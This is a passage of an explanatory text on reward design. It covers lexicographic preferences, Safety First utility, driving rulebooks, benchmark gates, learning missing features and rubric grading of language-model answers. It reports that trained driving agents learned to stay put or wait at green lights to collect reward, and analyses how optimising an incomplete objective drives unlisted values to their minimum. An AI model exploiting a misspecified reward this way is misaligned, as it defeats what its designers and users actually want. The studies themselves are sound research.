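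In 1954, Gérard Debreu showed that no real-valued function can represent a strict priority between continuous features. Suppose a function U did so for safety and smoothness, each measured from 0 to 1, with safety first. At any safety level x, the smoothest ride scores higher than the roughest, so there is a gap between U(x, 0) and U(x, 1). The gaps for different safety levels can't overlap, because the roughest ride at a higher level beats the smoothest at a lower one. Every gap contains a fraction, so each safety level would have its own fraction. That is impossible, because all the fractions can be put in a numbered list and the real numbers between 0 and 1 can't.

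The proof doesn't assume that U is a weighted sum, so a neural network with one output can't represent these preferences either. They satisfy preferential independence but violate continuity. They also lead to choices that few people would defend. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) attributes the unreasonableness of strict priority mainly to what it prescribes when options differ only slightly on the top priority. A ride that is very slightly less safe loses to the safer one, however much better it is in every other way.

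### Gambles and the Safety First axiom

When outcomes are uncertain, a yes-or-no feature such as whether the car crashes becomes a probability between 0 and 1, and the weights 4, 2 and 1 no longer put avoiding a crash strictly first. A legal, smooth ride with a 10 per cent chance of a crash has an expected score of 6.6, while an illegal, rough ride with no chance of a crash scores only 4.

Expected utility theory derives a single utility function from four axioms. The first three are that a person can compare any two gambles, that the comparisons are transitive, and that mixing both gambles with the same third one never changes the preference. The fourth is continuity, which means that for any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that without continuity, the person still maximises expected utility, but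 the utility is a ranked list of numbers (restated in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025). The second number matters only when two gambles have the same expected value on the first, and so on down the list.

Hausner's theorem doesn't specify how long the list must be. Shakerinava and colleagues get a list of two numbers by adding an axiom called Safety First. It singles out one disastrous outcome and requires that any gamble with a chance of disaster, however small, be worse than every gamble with no such chance. Preferences among safe gambles must still be continuous. A safe outcome has the utility (0, u), where u is an ordinary utility, and the disaster has (−1, 0). The person first minimises the probability of disaster and uses u only to break ties. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* proves a related theorem, which assumes continuity within one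 set of gambles and applies an axiom of incommensurable preference to those outside it.

Shakerinava and colleagues then apply the result to decisions made in sequence, assuming that past events don't change preferences about the future. The second utility follows the rule

u₂(now) = (chance that the future is safe) × (reward now) + γ × u₂(later),

where γ is a discount factor. Ten points earned just before a 10 per cent chance of disaster count as nine, because points earned on the way to a disaster are worth nothing. An ordinary sum of rewards lets a car keep its points for progress after it crashes.

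Planning can remain fairly simple without continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that some fixed rule for choosing actions, with no randomness, is best from every starting state, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Their theorem assumes that every utility in the list is discounted, which isn't true of the probability of disaster in the Safety First case. For trips with a fixed number of steps, though, a planner can find the best action at each step by working backward from the end.

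A common alternative is to maximise reward while keeping risk below a fixed limit. The best policy may then have to be random, and it can depend on the starting state. Preferences with such a limit violate both the independence and continuity axioms of expected utility theory.

### Can a large penalty do the same job?

No finite crash penalty satisfies Safety First. Suppose a shortcut saves time worth 1 point and adds a probability p of a crash, and the penalty for a crash is C points. The expected penalty is pC, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut whenever p is less than 1/C. With a penalty of 1,000, it accepts any added risk below one in 1,000. Raising the penalty to a billion lowers the limit to one in a billion, but the robot still accepts any risk smaller than that.

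This argument depends on allowing every possible probability. In a single known environment with finitely many states and actions, a planner can consider only finitely many fixed rules of behaviour. There is then a smallest nonzero difference in risk between them, so a large enough penalty outweighs any gain in reward. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that a simpler, single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. But no designer can pick one penalty in advance that works in every environment.

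People might not want Safety First. They accept small risks all the time, for instance by driving to a restaurant when they could eat at home. Under Safety First, if staying home carried no risk, no meal could justify the drive. At the US Department of Transportation's figure of $11.60 for a one-in-a-million risk of death, a passenger who would pay $5 to save ten minutes would accept an added risk of up to about 0.43 in a million to save that time. A large finite weight on safety, rather than a strict priority, correctly describes this passenger's preferences.

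One firm choice to accept a small risk for some other benefit is enough to refute Safety First, but no set of answers can prove it. If a person refuses every risk in a questionnaire, a finite penalty large enough to rule out the smallest of those risks would also explain all the answers. The case for a strict priority must therefore rest on something else, such as a law or a designer's decision that a machine should never make certain trades. Shakerinava and colleagues themselves say that objectives which can't be traded off may be less common in practice.

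### Learning a ranked list of rewards

In *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022) present LORI, a program that learns several ranked rewards from comparisons. It assumes that people ignore small differences. For each reward rᵢ, the probability that option A is clearly better than option B is

1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢ(rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B) − εᵢ))).

The threshold εᵢ is the difference at which this probability reaches one half, and αᵢ controls the noise. If neither option is clearly better on the first reward, the choice depends on the second reward. The program finds the rewards and thresholds that make the observed choices most probable. With one reward and a threshold of zero, the model reduces to the logistic choice model.

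Hüyük and colleagues tested LORI on simulated cancer treatment. The artificial expert's first priority was an average white blood cell count of at least 5, and its second was the smallest possible tumour. After training on 1,000 noisy comparisons, LORI correctly predicted 92.4 per cent of new ones, against 89.1 per cent for T-REX, which learns a single reward. Treatment plans trained on LORI's rewards beat the simulated clinicians' plans 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 65.7 per cent for T-REX and 75.1 per cent for the best possible plan.

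The expert in this test followed the same ranked model that LORI assumes, so the result shows that LORI can recover ranked preferences when they exist. It doesn't rule out approximating them with a single reward, since a large weight on the cell count, capped at 5, would produce nearly the same priorities.

They also used LORI to describe how the United States allocates livers for transplant. The data covered 4,070 patients and 3,942 livers, which gave about 2.45 million comparisons. The two features were a patient's need, based on expected survival without a transplant, and benefit, the extra days of life the transplant would give. In the reward T-REX learned, one day of need was always worth about 1.6 days of benefit. LORI put nearly all the weight in its first reward on need and nearly all the weight in its second on benefit. Under LORI's rewards, benefit can't outweigh a difference in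 need of more than 65 days.

That finding is weaker than a strict priority. Hüyük and colleagues write that the patient with greater need is then guaranteed the organ, but their formula gives that patient only a better than even chance. If one patient's need is greater by 100 days and the other would benefit far more, the needier patient gets the organ about 62 per cent of the time. The ranking itself is plausible, because the American system first offers livers according to how sick patients are, and doctors may then decline an offer and wait for a more beneficial one.

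### Slack and the cycles it can cause

A robot that gives strict priority to avoiding risk will almost never consider its second goal, because two plans rarely have exactly the same risk. Lexicographic reinforcement learning, which Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári studied in 1998, therefore often allows some slack. The program first finds the best achievable value for the top goal and keeps every action that comes within a chosen distance of it. From these it keeps the actions that do best on the second goal, again with some slack, and continues down the list. According to Shakerinava and colleagues, Wray and colleagues proved in 2015 that a planning algorithm of this kind converges, and Skalse and colleagues added a family of learning algorithms in 2022. Shakerinava and colleagues still describe such problems as challenging to solve.

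Slack can make preferences circular. Suppose a passenger chooses the safer route unless the crash risks differ by at most 1 in a million, in which case they choose the faster one.

| Route | Crashes per million trips | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 |
| B | 0.6 | 20 |
| C | 1.2 | 10 |

The passenger prefers B to A and C to B because the differences in risk are small enough to ignore. But the passenger prefers A to C because their risks differ by more than 1 in a million. Hüyük and colleagues use a similar example to show that a single reward can't always replace two rewards ranked by priority.

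Measuring slack from the safest available route avoids the circle, but closing a route the robot wasn't going to use can then change its choice. When all three routes are open, A is the safest, B is within the slack and C isn't, so the robot takes B. If A closes, B becomes the safest and C is now within the slack, so the robot takes C, which has twice the risk of B.

### Rulebooks for driving

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how nuTonomy used priorities in its self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules with a partial ranking. Each rule scores a trajectory by how badly the trajectory violates it, so a rule is a feature for which lower is better. The speed rule might measure how long the car exceeds the limit, and the rule against hitting people might measure the energy transferred to human bodies.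 The degree of violation matters because a car sometimes has to break a rule, and it should then break it as little as possible.

One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule it violates less. Suppose a car meets an obstacle in its lane and has four options:

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Leaves its lane | Passes too close |
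|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes |
| b | No | No | Yes |
| c | No | Yes | No |
| d (longer than c) | No | Yes | No |

Not being blocked ranks highest and a short path ranks lowest, while neither lane keeping nor clearance ranks above the other. The rulebook puts b above a, and c above d above a, but it doesn't rank b against c or d. Putting lane keeping above clearance gives the order b, c, d, a from best to worst, while the opposite choice gives c, d, b, a. A regulator can therefore fix the most important priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers.

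Rulebooks can include weighted sums, since a designer may replace two rules of equal rank with a sum that gives each a positive weight. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats the usual weighted reward as the case in which all rules have equal rank, and strict priority as the case in which every rule has its own rank. Until the designer chooses the weights for equally ranked rules, one option beats another on those rules only if it does at least as well on all of them and better on some.

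Censi and colleagues tested the planner of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second by giving it false data that two vehicles had suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, too close to avoid a collision. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner chose to swerve and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault took strict priority over avoiding others, the planner chose to stay in its lane and accept a faster impact. Many people would object to accepting a harder crash to avoid blame. Censi and colleagues argue that such priorities belong in national or global regulations, after public debate, and shouldn't be left to engineers.

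Their production cars used about 15 rules, and they estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. The right order, like the right weights, may also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, sorts rules into groups such as safety, road compliance and passenger comfort, and lets designers reorder whole groups for different driving contexts.

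The original rulebooks compare trajectories only after everything that happens is known. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, extends them to planning by giving each rule its own measure of risk and its own limit:

violation = max(risk − limit, 0).

The risk could be the average violation, the worst case, or the average over the worst tenth of outcomes. All plans below the limit count as equally good on that rule, so lower-ranked rules can decide between them. Unlike slack, a limit never produces circular preferences, because each plan's violation doesn't depend on the alternatives. With a limit of 1 crash per million trips, routes A and B have no violation and C has 0.2. The order is B, A, C, and B remains the first choice if A is closed. Just above the limit, however, it is again true that no saving in time can make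 up for even the smallest further increase in risk.

### Gates and multiplied penalties

Driving benchmarks often combine a weighted sum with a gate, a factor that sets the whole score to zero after a serious failure. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes the scores used by two benchmarks, nuPlan and CARLA. nuPlan takes a weighted average of progress, time to collision, compliance with speed limits and comfort, but sets the score to zero if the car causes a collision or commits another major violation. CARLA multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor that shrinks with every infraction. NAVSIM, another benchmark, also multiplies a weighted average by factors for collisions and for leaving the drivable area.

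A gate works much like a strict priority when it scores finished drives. Every drive with a collision scores zero, below any collision-free drive with a positive score. But the gate gives a gentle bump and a fatal crash the same score, and it offers much less protection when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a cautious plan always scores 80 and a fast plan scores 90 unless it crashes. A car that maximises its average score will choose the fast plan as long as the chance of a crash is below one in nine.

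A designer can also write a gate as a linear reward. If g equals 1 when there is no collision and 0 otherwise, then multiplying a weighted sum of features by g gives a weighted sum of new features gφ₁, gφ₂ and so on. These are like the conjunctions that capture a dislike of speeding near police.

CaRL applies multiplication during training. At each step, the car's reward is

reward = (percentage of the route completed in this step) × (product of penalty factors) − T.

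The factors equal 1 when the car behaves well and fall below 1 when it doesn't, such as when it speeds. A collision ends the episode, so the car loses any reward it could still have earned. T is a small final penalty of 1 for collisions and running red lights, and 0 otherwise. Jaeger and colleagues keep it small so that, early in training, the car isn't punished for starting to drive. Factors the car can't avoid triggering at first, such as those for comfort, must stay above zero, or the car would receive no reward to learn from.

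Like many earlier rewards that Knox and colleagues examined, this design can score a car that crashes above one that stays parked. Without discounting, a car that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway along the route earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car earns nothing. A crash also loses the car fewer points the later it happens, from about 101 at the start of the route to little more than 1 at the end.

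Jaeger and colleagues compared CaRL's reward with that of Roach, an earlier driving program whose reward adds up terms for speed, position and direction. They trained cars on each reward with two mini-batch sizes (the number of simulated steps used for each training update). The table gives the CARLA driving score, out of 100, averaged over five training runs.

| Training reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
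|---|---|---|
| Roach's sum | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL's product | 21 | 38 |

With the larger batch, cars trained on the summed reward learned not to drive at all on many routes, since staying put still earned points for position and direction. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger batches smooth the training signal, which makes it harder for training to move past behavior like this. Even with the smaller batch, cars sometimes learned to wait at green lights, because the reward gave them points for standing still once the light turned red again. CaRL's reward allowed much larger training runs. With 300 million simulated steps and a mini-batch of 16,384, its score rose to 64. A planner that used hand-written rules and had extra information about the hazards ahead scored 73.

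The comparison shows that one reward was easier to train on with large batches, but it doesn't show that products can express preferences that sums can't. Training on the same summed reward gave scores of both 34 and 2. The two rewards also use different features. Roach's terms compare the car's speed, position and direction with ideal values set by hand-written rules, while CaRL's reward mainly measures progress. CaRL's reward is itself a weighted sum of two features, with a weight of 1 on penalised progress and −1 on ending the drive with a collision or a red-light violation.

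## When the feature list leaves something out

Conjunctions, priorities and gates all combine features that a designer has already chosen. If the list omits something a person cares about, changing the weights or the combining rule can't reliably make up for it, because both apply only to the listed features. A missing feature is one cause of misspecification, which means that no reward function the learner can consider matches the person's preferences.

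### How the wrong feature gets the credit

Suppose a robot arm carries cups across a table that has a laptop on it. The owner wants short paths and wants the cup kept low so it won't break if the robot drops it. The robot has no feature for height above the table. It measures only how much longer a path is than the straight line, in tenths of a metre, and how many seconds the cup spends above the laptop.

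| Path | Extra length | Seconds above the laptop | Height in tenths of a metre (not measured) | Owner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, around the laptop | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| High, over the laptop | 0 | 2 | 4 | −4 |

The owner's true weights are −1 on extra length, −1 on height and 0 on time above the laptop. Under the logistic choice model, the owner picks the low path 88 per cent of the time.

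The low path here has to go around the laptop, so it also spends less time above it. Suppose the robot already has the correct weight of −1 on extra length. Compared with the high path, the low path has one more unit of extra length and two fewer units of laptop time, a difference of (1, −2). If the owner chooses the low path 88 per cent of the time, the log-odds are 2, so the weight w on laptop time must satisfy −1 − 2w = 2, which gives w = −1.5. The robot therefore strongly penalizes passing over the laptop, even though the owner doesn't mind it at all.

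More answers to the question make the robot more certain of a wrong number. The standard error of the laptop weight is about 0.15 after 100 answers and about 0.05 after 1,000. In general, if the difference in height is always k times the difference in laptop time, the learned laptop weight is the true one plus k times the weight on height. In this example, k is 1.5.

The wrong weight predicts the owner's answers to this question perfectly, but fails when height and laptop time no longer vary together. If somebody takes the laptop away, the robot scores the high, straight path at 0 and the longer, low path at −1. It then predicts that the owner will choose the low path 27 per cent of the time, but the true figure is still 88 per cent. Even with the laptop there, the robot gives a low detour and a high detour the same score, because both avoid the laptop.

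The omission shows up differently when the questions are more varied. Suppose there is no laptop, and half the questions pair a high, straight path with a low one that is one unit longer. The other half pair two paths at the same height, one of them a unit longer. Length is the only measured difference, and it is the same in every question, yet the owner picks the longer path 88 per cent of the time in the first half and 27 per cent in the second. The best single weight on extra length is about +0.3, which predicts 57 per cent for every question, so the owner's clear preferences look like near-indifference, as with the driver who slows down near police.

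### Estimating confidence along with the weights

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, treat that apparent indifference as a warning. They use the maximum-entropy model with the reward multiplied by β, which measures how reliably people choose what they want. They write costs instead of rewards, which only changes the sign. Most methods fix β, but they estimate it along with the weights. They keep the weight vector at length 1 so that only β measures reliability.

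For demonstrations, the program considers 19 weight directions over three features and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. It starts with equal belief in all 171 combinations. After each demonstration, it multiplies its belief in each combination by the probability of that demonstration under the combination, using 1,500 sample trajectories to approximate the full set of possible ones. If one weight vector fits well, belief concentrates on that vector with a high β. If the most likely β is below a threshold for every weight vector, no hypothesis explains what the person did. The robot can then stop and ask, or ignore the input and carry on.

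Twelve people guided a real robot arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which no feature measured, the robot's belief spread almost evenly over the weights and settled on the lowest values of β.

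The researchers then changed the starting position, and some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. From those paths, the program inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. The numerical example above has the same problem. Its learned weights, (−1, −1.5), correspond to a β of about 1.8, which is higher than the 1.4 that the owner's true weights would give. The confidence check can't detect a missing feature when another feature accounts for the same behavior.

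Low confidence can also come from the way a listed feature is defined, rather than from a missing feature. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually. The feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the best path under it dropped to the table at once. A single demonstration therefore fitted poorly, and the robot needed all 12 demonstrations to identify the right weights clearly.

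Physical corrections need a quicker calculation, because the arm is moving. The program compares the person's push, u, with the gentlest push, u*, that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions in the push and λ is the cost of effort. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table pushes straight down, which is efficient, so β is high. If the push goes mostly sideways and happens to lower the cup a little, β is low, and the person probably wanted something else. Using earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew, the program converts β into a probability that the push concerns a known feature. It scales the usual change in the weights by that probability.

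Twelve new participants corrected the arm in four tasks. It carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. For each fault, the robot's feature list included the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Every participant used both the new method and the standard one, which learns fully from every push. The main measure was regret, the gap between the features of the robot's path and those of the path it should have taken.

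When the feature was missing, regret was significantly lower with estimated confidence (p = 0.001), and the weights changed less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, the methods did not differ significantly on either measure. In a questionnaire, participants reported less unwanted learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but they didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. One would expect this, because a robot that ignores a push meant to correct the cup's angle avoids learning something false but still holds the cup at the wrong angle.

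Bobu and colleagues think the method's biggest limitation is that a robot may explain an input fairly well with the wrong hypothesis and treat the rest as slight noise. A richer set of hypotheses makes this more likely, and only more data, and more varied data, can expose it. The method also can't distinguish a poor list of features from a poor model of how people choose, or a missing feature from a wrong rule for combining features. For example, if the robot only added up its features, a driver who speeds except near police would produce a low β, just as a missing feature would.

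### What optimising an incomplete list can cost

A missing feature can lead to wrong predictions, but it can do more harm when a machine optimises the incomplete reward, because the machine can gain reward by giving up whatever was left out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this in a world with several attributes, all of which a person wants more of. The attributes compete for limited resources, and the robot's objective includes only some of them.

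Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, and improve its objective.

That needn't be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. The main theorem gives conditions under which the person ends up below any level of utility one cares to name:

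- For every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
- Some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, where the depth required depends on the level.

Under these conditions, the result holds for every fixed objective that increases with the attributes it includes, however it is optimised. If the first condition fails, some incomplete objective can be optimised in a way that keeps returning the person to an acceptable state.

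The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns or rising costs, so it may fail when utility and costs are both linear. Suppose utility is x + y, the budget is x + 2y ≤ 10, and the robot maximises x alone. Each unit of y it gives up makes room for two units of x, so the person keeps gaining however far y falls, and leaving out y does no harm.

In their main example, a company ranks posts for its users. It cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but includes only the first two in the ranking system's objective. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 while diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources to revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue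 and engagement are at 7.07 and the other two are at zero, although the system's objective has risen the whole time.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present this example as meeting the theorem's conditions, but the loss here is bounded. The theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources, whereas pushing diversity below zero would use up the budget again. A robot arm's limited reach similarly limits the harm from ignoring height, though the arm will still raise the cup whenever that shortens the path.

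Two remedies provably work in this model. If the robot can hold every unmentioned attribute constant, any gain on a suitable objective is a real gain, but nobody knows how to make a robot do this for many attributes that nobody has listed. The other remedy is to keep revising the objective so that it mentions the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources needed to increase them. In the example, the objective should mention revenue and engagement until all four amounts reach 5, when the company should stop. The second remedy is guaranteed to work only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond.

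### Treating the written reward as evidence

A more cautious robot doesn't take its reward literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that must reach a target. She tests it on grass and dirt paths and never thinks of lava. A reward that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour in her tests, so the robot can't infer from her choice of reward how she feels about lava.

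The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in their own test environment:

P(written reward given true weights w) ∝ e^(βw·Φ),

where Φ is the list of average feature totals that the written reward produces in that environment. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over the true weights. Every path in Alice's tests has a lava total of zero, so the lava weight never affects the calculation, and the robot stays exactly as uncertain about it as it was at the start. The exact calculation is intractable because it compares the written reward with every other reward Alice might have written. One approximation has the robot work out how it would behave in the test environment, pretend that Alice demonstrated that behaviour β times, and run maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on the result.

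The robot then plans to avoid risk. Suppose a lava cell might be worth anything from −10 to +10 points, and crossing it saves 2 points of walking. On average the shortcut gains 2 points, but in the worst case it loses 8, so a cautious robot walks round the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their approach substantially outperformed a robot that took the written reward literally. The drawback is that a cautious robot would also walk round a harmless new carpet.

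The approach can work without a lava detector, provided the robot's raw sensor readings differ on lava. It can't help an arm that doesn't register height in any form. The robot must also consider a wide enough set of possible true rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that this set can differ from the set the designer chose from, so a robot can allow for penalties that the designer had no way to write.

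### Teaching the missing feature

Caution limits the damage, but the owner still wants the cup kept low. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) proposed that a robot with low confidence should ask the person to teach it the missing feature directly. Their method, FERL, uses a new kind of input called a feature trace. To teach height, a person would start with the robot's arm high above the table and bring it steadily down. The person doesn't have to give any numbers, only to keep the feature's value decreasing.

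Every earlier state in a trace should have a higher feature value than every later one, so a trace with 31 states provides 465 comparisons. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons, using the logistic choice model with feature values in place of rewards. Training also pushes all starting states towards one value and all end states towards another, which puts the traces on a common scale. The robot adds the new feature to the list with a weight of zero, then uses the correction it couldn't explain to update the weight.

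*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a real robot arm with six features, taught by someone who knew the algorithm. Four traces were enough to teach distance to the table or to a laptop. A feature for passing between two objects needed more traces, and the network learned only its general shape. The researchers also had to choose the network's inputs. When they gave it both positions and orientations, it picked up chance correlations between them, so a learned feature can also give credit to the wrong input. They therefore used either positions or orientations for each feature.

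Twelve novices then used a simulator to teach three features, with ten traces each. The features they taught were far closer to the true ones than untrained networks were, and not significantly worse than an expert's (p = 0.096). All twelve had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Abstract features, such as comfort, and features with sharp boundaries would probably be harder to teach.

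### Learning features and weights together

The usual alternative is to let a neural network learn the features. The last layer of such a network is often a weighted sum, so the reward is still w·φ(s), but training determines φ as well as w. The fifth feature that Katz and colleagues added to their driving model was a single learned term of this kind. Gaussian-process rewards don't use a weighted sum. Programs that build conjunctions still need a designer to list simple measurements.

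Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with a network trained on demonstrations by the maximum-entropy method. In the first set of tests, the robot knew two features, one of them irrelevant, and lacked a third. The network received the arm's raw measurements, and its last layer combined what it learned from them with the two known features. FERL's reward was closer to the true one for every amount of data, even though each demonstration gave the network about twice as many states as a trace gave FERL. They measured the error over 10,000 positions, many far from anything in training, so the comparison covers new situations. FERL also did better when novices had taught its features in the simulator and the network still learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

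The second set of tests started with no features at all.

| Features in the true reward | FERL's data | Network's data | Result with expert teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 10 traces and 1 demonstration | Up to 10 demonstrations | Similar behaviour |
| 2 | Up to 20 traces and 2 demonstrations | Up to 20 demonstrations | FERL better |
| 3 | Up to 30 traces and 3 demonstrations | Up to 30 demonstrations | FERL better |

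FERL had no reliable advantage here when it used novices' features. Errors in several features may have added up, but the training conditions also differed. The novices used a mouse in a simulator, while the network again learned from an expert on the real arm.

These results favour learning features separately when data are scarce. However, the true rewards were weighted sums of one to three features that a person could teach one at a time, which is the structure FERL assumes. The tests don't show how FERL would do if the reward depended on interactions between features, and the network might catch up with far more demonstrations. Putting a weighted sum on top of a network doesn't provide the same benefit, because learning weights for features from networks with random settings did consistently worse than training the whole network.

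The last layer's weights are also hard to interpret. For example, if two learned features, a and b, each have a weight of 1, then the features a + b and a − b with weights of 1 and 0 give the same reward, and nothing in the data favours one description over the other. In FERL, the person knows what each feature is meant to represent, so its weight can be interpreted much like a weight on a hand-designed feature, as long as the network learned what the person meant to teach.

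### Asking about features that teaching neglected

A feature can be on the list and still get the wrong weight because the person didn't attend to it while teaching. Someone demonstrating how to carry coffee may watch the laptop and forget how close the cup comes to a bystander. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026) addresses this problem.

The method first sorts the features into three groups: well taught, poorly taught, and irrelevant to the task. An earlier technique identifies the poorly taught features from variation in the demonstrations, and a language model identifies the irrelevant ones. The program then keeps what it learned about the weights of the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the poorly taught ones, and holds the weights of irrelevant features near zero so that they aren't wrongly credited with explaining the person's behavior.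 Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the poorly taught features, so questions chosen by the standard information-gain rule focus on those. The robot can also tell the person which features to focus on.

A simulated robot arm carried a utensil or a coffee cup in scenes with four relevant features and four irrelevant objects. Averaged over 20 combinations of neglected features, the method earned 13.0 per cent more reward than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3 per cent more after ten. The largest gap was 30.8 per cent. Explanations helped at first, but when only one feature was neglected, performance later declined. A person who considers only the distance to the bystander gives no information about how that distance trades off against the other features.

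Twelve people then answered ten questions per task under each of four conditions. The adjusted beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward (both p < 0.001), and using both improved it more than their separate effects would suggest. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, but participants didn't clearly prefer having them, and one said they liked balancing the features themselves. The researchers gave the program the correct list of neglected features, so the study doesn't test whether the program can identify them itself. If it wrongly marks a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards good evidence. It also can't ask about height if height isn't on its feature list.

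### Changing the list through language

The easiest way to point out a missing feature may be to describe it in words. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (October 2026) presents FLEX, which uses the language model GPT-4o to edit a robot's features after a spoken or typed correction. If somebody says not to spill coffee on their laptop, the model first checks whether an existing feature covers the complaint. If none does, it names a new feature and writes the code to compute it. It then looks for a broader purpose and may widen "distance to the laptop" to "distance to electronics", before removing features that seem irrelevant. The robot learns the weights from demonstrations as usual.

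Seven small navigation tests each required a different mix of these edits. The table shows the reward earned in five of them, where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst. One competing method could only add features, another started with a very long list and could only remove features from it, and the third asked the language model for a complete new list in one step.

| Edits needed | FLEX | Adding only | Removing only | New list in one step |
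|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Widen | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Remove | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and remove | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

In a simulated arm task with five corrections in a row, FLEX learned the right reward after one or two and kept it, while the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated. Adding features to make up for a missing one is therefore risky, because each extra feature is another that a method can wrongly credit. The test favours FLEX, however, because the researchers designed the sequences to require all three edits, and only FLEX was built to make them all.

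Twelve people also typed their own corrections. They rated FLEX above the add-only method for task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended changes. Its only clear advantage over the remove-only method was in understanding intent. The researchers had set the preferences that people were correcting towards, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and a language model can easily guess the reason for that one. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that the method breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. The method also ignores what a correction implies about weights. If distance from the laptop is already a feature and the owner asks the robot to stay even further away, the robot has to learn the larger weight from demonstrations.

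## Weighted checklists for training and grading language models

Developers of language models now use weighted sums of hand-designed features to score answers to questions that have no single correct answer. A person or a model writes a list of criteria for a good answer, called a rubric, and gives each criterion a number of points. A second model, the grader, marks each one as met or not met. The usual score is

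score = (points of all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points).

The criteria are yes-or-no features and the points are their weights. A designer can write a criterion in words, such as "tells the user early and clearly to seek emergency care", and the grader can check it without the formula that a driving feature needs. Most rubrics apply to a single question, so designers usually assign the weights instead of learning them from someone's choices.

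Using a separate rubric for each question removes many of the interactions that cause trouble in driving. For example, a criterion about calling an ambulance doesn't appear in the rubric for a question about sunscreen. The remaining interactions are between parts of the same answer.

### A dangerous answer with the higher score

Suppose someone taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks what to take for a headache. Ibuprofen would raise their risk of serious bleeding. One answer is fluent and thorough but suggests alternating paracetamol with ibuprofen, while a plainer one says to take paracetamol and tell the warfarin clinic.

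| Criterion | Points | Fluent answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends paracetamol | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Advises telling the warfarin clinic | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Explains common causes of headache | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Suggests rest and fluids | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Recommends ibuprofen | −7 | −7 | 0 |
| Total, out of 20 | | 13 | 10 |

The dangerous answer scores higher, 0.65 to 0.50. Any penalty above 10 would reverse the order, so for this pair the weights are at fault. To rank every answer with the error below every answer without it, the penalty would have to exceed 20, the sum of all the other points. This is the condition for strict priority given earlier, and each helpful criterion added raises the penalty required.

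*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes measuring this weakness by failure score retention, the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting all the others. If avoiding ibuprofen is the only core criterion here, an answer that fails it can keep 65 per cent of the score.

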